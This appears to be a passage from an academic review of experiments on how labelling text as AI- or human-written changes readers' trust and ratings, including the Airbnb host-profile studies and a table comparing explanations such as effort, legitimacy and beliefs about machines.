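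The human label named an expert from a top firm, so credentials may explain part of any increase in ratings. Zhang and Gosline argue against this because satisfaction did not rise among people who knew that such experts might have written the texts. But those people couldn't tell whether an expert had written a given text, so they had little reason to rate it higher. They rated both kinds of text lower than the other groups did, which suggests that not knowing who wrote something may itself put readers off.

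Other comparisons with unlabelled text had mixed results. The AI label lowered ratings of headlines and of John's thanks, while the human label seemed to raise ratings of the news comments in Nahar and colleagues' study. The difference may depend on whether readers assume that a person wrote the unlabelled text. They are more likely to assume this about a friend's message than about an anonymous comment in 2026. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people in the unlabelled group who they thought had written the text.

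In the studies by Reis and colleagues, medical replies labelled as the joint work of a physician and an AI scored as low as those labelled AI. A human premium could also explain this result. If readers give extra credit only to purely human work, a reply with any AI involvement would get none.

### When only some people use AI

The label's effect may also depend on whether other people are using AI. Jakesch and colleagues showed people ten profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by the hosts themselves. In the first study, half the participants were told that the site's AI system wrote every host's profile, and watched a short video of it working. The other half believed that the hosts had written their own. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.64 out of 100 for trustworthiness.

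With 389 people in the analysis, this result makes an effect much larger than d = 0.2 unlikely. However, the researchers had excluded anyone whose average rating was unusually high or low, which may have removed a few people who strongly distrusted the AI profiles.

In two further studies, participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others. Participants now trusted a host less when the profile was labeled as AI-written or when they suspected that AI had written it. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

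Contrast may be one reason, since people notice a difference more when they see both AI and human profiles. It can't be necessary for a label effect, because participants in the studies by Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues saw only one label and still reacted to it. But contrast may make a weak effect visible. In the pooled studies by Zehnle and colleagues, the penalty was twice as large when people judged both an AI and a human.

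The mixture also changes what readers can infer about a host from AI use. When the site writes everyone's profile, AI use is normal, and readers can't judge a host's effort or honesty from an AI profile. When only some hosts have AI profiles, readers may wonder why those hosts didn't write their own. The explanations based on effort, character and legitimacy all predict a larger penalty in the mixed case.

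Researchers could separate the effect of contrast from that of choice by assigning the AI system to hosts at random. Readers would still see both kinds of profile, but an AI profile would no longer reflect the host's decision. If trust still fell, contrast would be the more likely reason.

### Where the explanations make the same prediction

The table compares the explanations with four findings. Participants rated AI-labelled replies lower mainly on shared feeling and care. Labels that named both a human and an AI lowered ratings in the medical studies, but not when a journalist had led the work on an article. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people wrote slightly less to a partner they believed was an AI. In the virtual interviews by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, people were less afraid of being judged when they believed the interviewer was automated.

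| Explanation | Larger drop for sympathy than for information | Drop for "human + AI" labels | Shorter replies to a supposed AI | Less fear of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can't feel or care | Yes | Unclear, because a person who can care took part | Yes, because nobody is there to take an interest | Yes |
| A reply costs AI no effort | Yes, because effort shows concern | Yes, but smaller than for AI alone | Yes, if people match their partner's effort | No clear prediction |
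| Words reveal less about the sender | Yes, because sympathy depends more on who the sender is | Yes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| AI use seems illegitimate | Only if people accept AI less for sympathy | Yes, unless people see the human as doing the real work | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| General beliefs about machines | Yes, if people think machines are good with facts and bad with feelings | Yes, if the word "AI" is enough to trigger the belief | Yes, if people think machines need only brief input | Yes, if people think machines are neutral |

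Almost every explanation predicts a larger drop for sympathy, so that result does little to show which one is right, although researchers often cite it as evidence that people want an author who can feel. The mixed labels are more informative. The effort explanation predicts that a reply labelled as written by a physician and an AI will score between those labelled physician alone and AI alone, but it scored as low as the one labelled AI alone. This fits better with the explanation that the word "AI" triggers a belief, though that explanation fits the headline results less well, because the penalty disappeared there even though the word remained.

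Missing effort and improper AI use don't easily explain the reduced fear of judgement. It fits equally well with the belief that AI can't feel and the belief that machines are neutral, and the same person may hold both. General beliefs about machines can explain every finding in the table, but only by assuming a different belief for each one.

Distracting some readers would test the media equation, and it could also help show whether the label lowers ratings through a mental shortcut or a considered belief. Distracted people should rely more on shortcuts, so if the label works as a shortcut, it should lower their ratings more than other people's. If it works through a considered belief that machines can't care, it should lower both groups' ratings by about the same amount.
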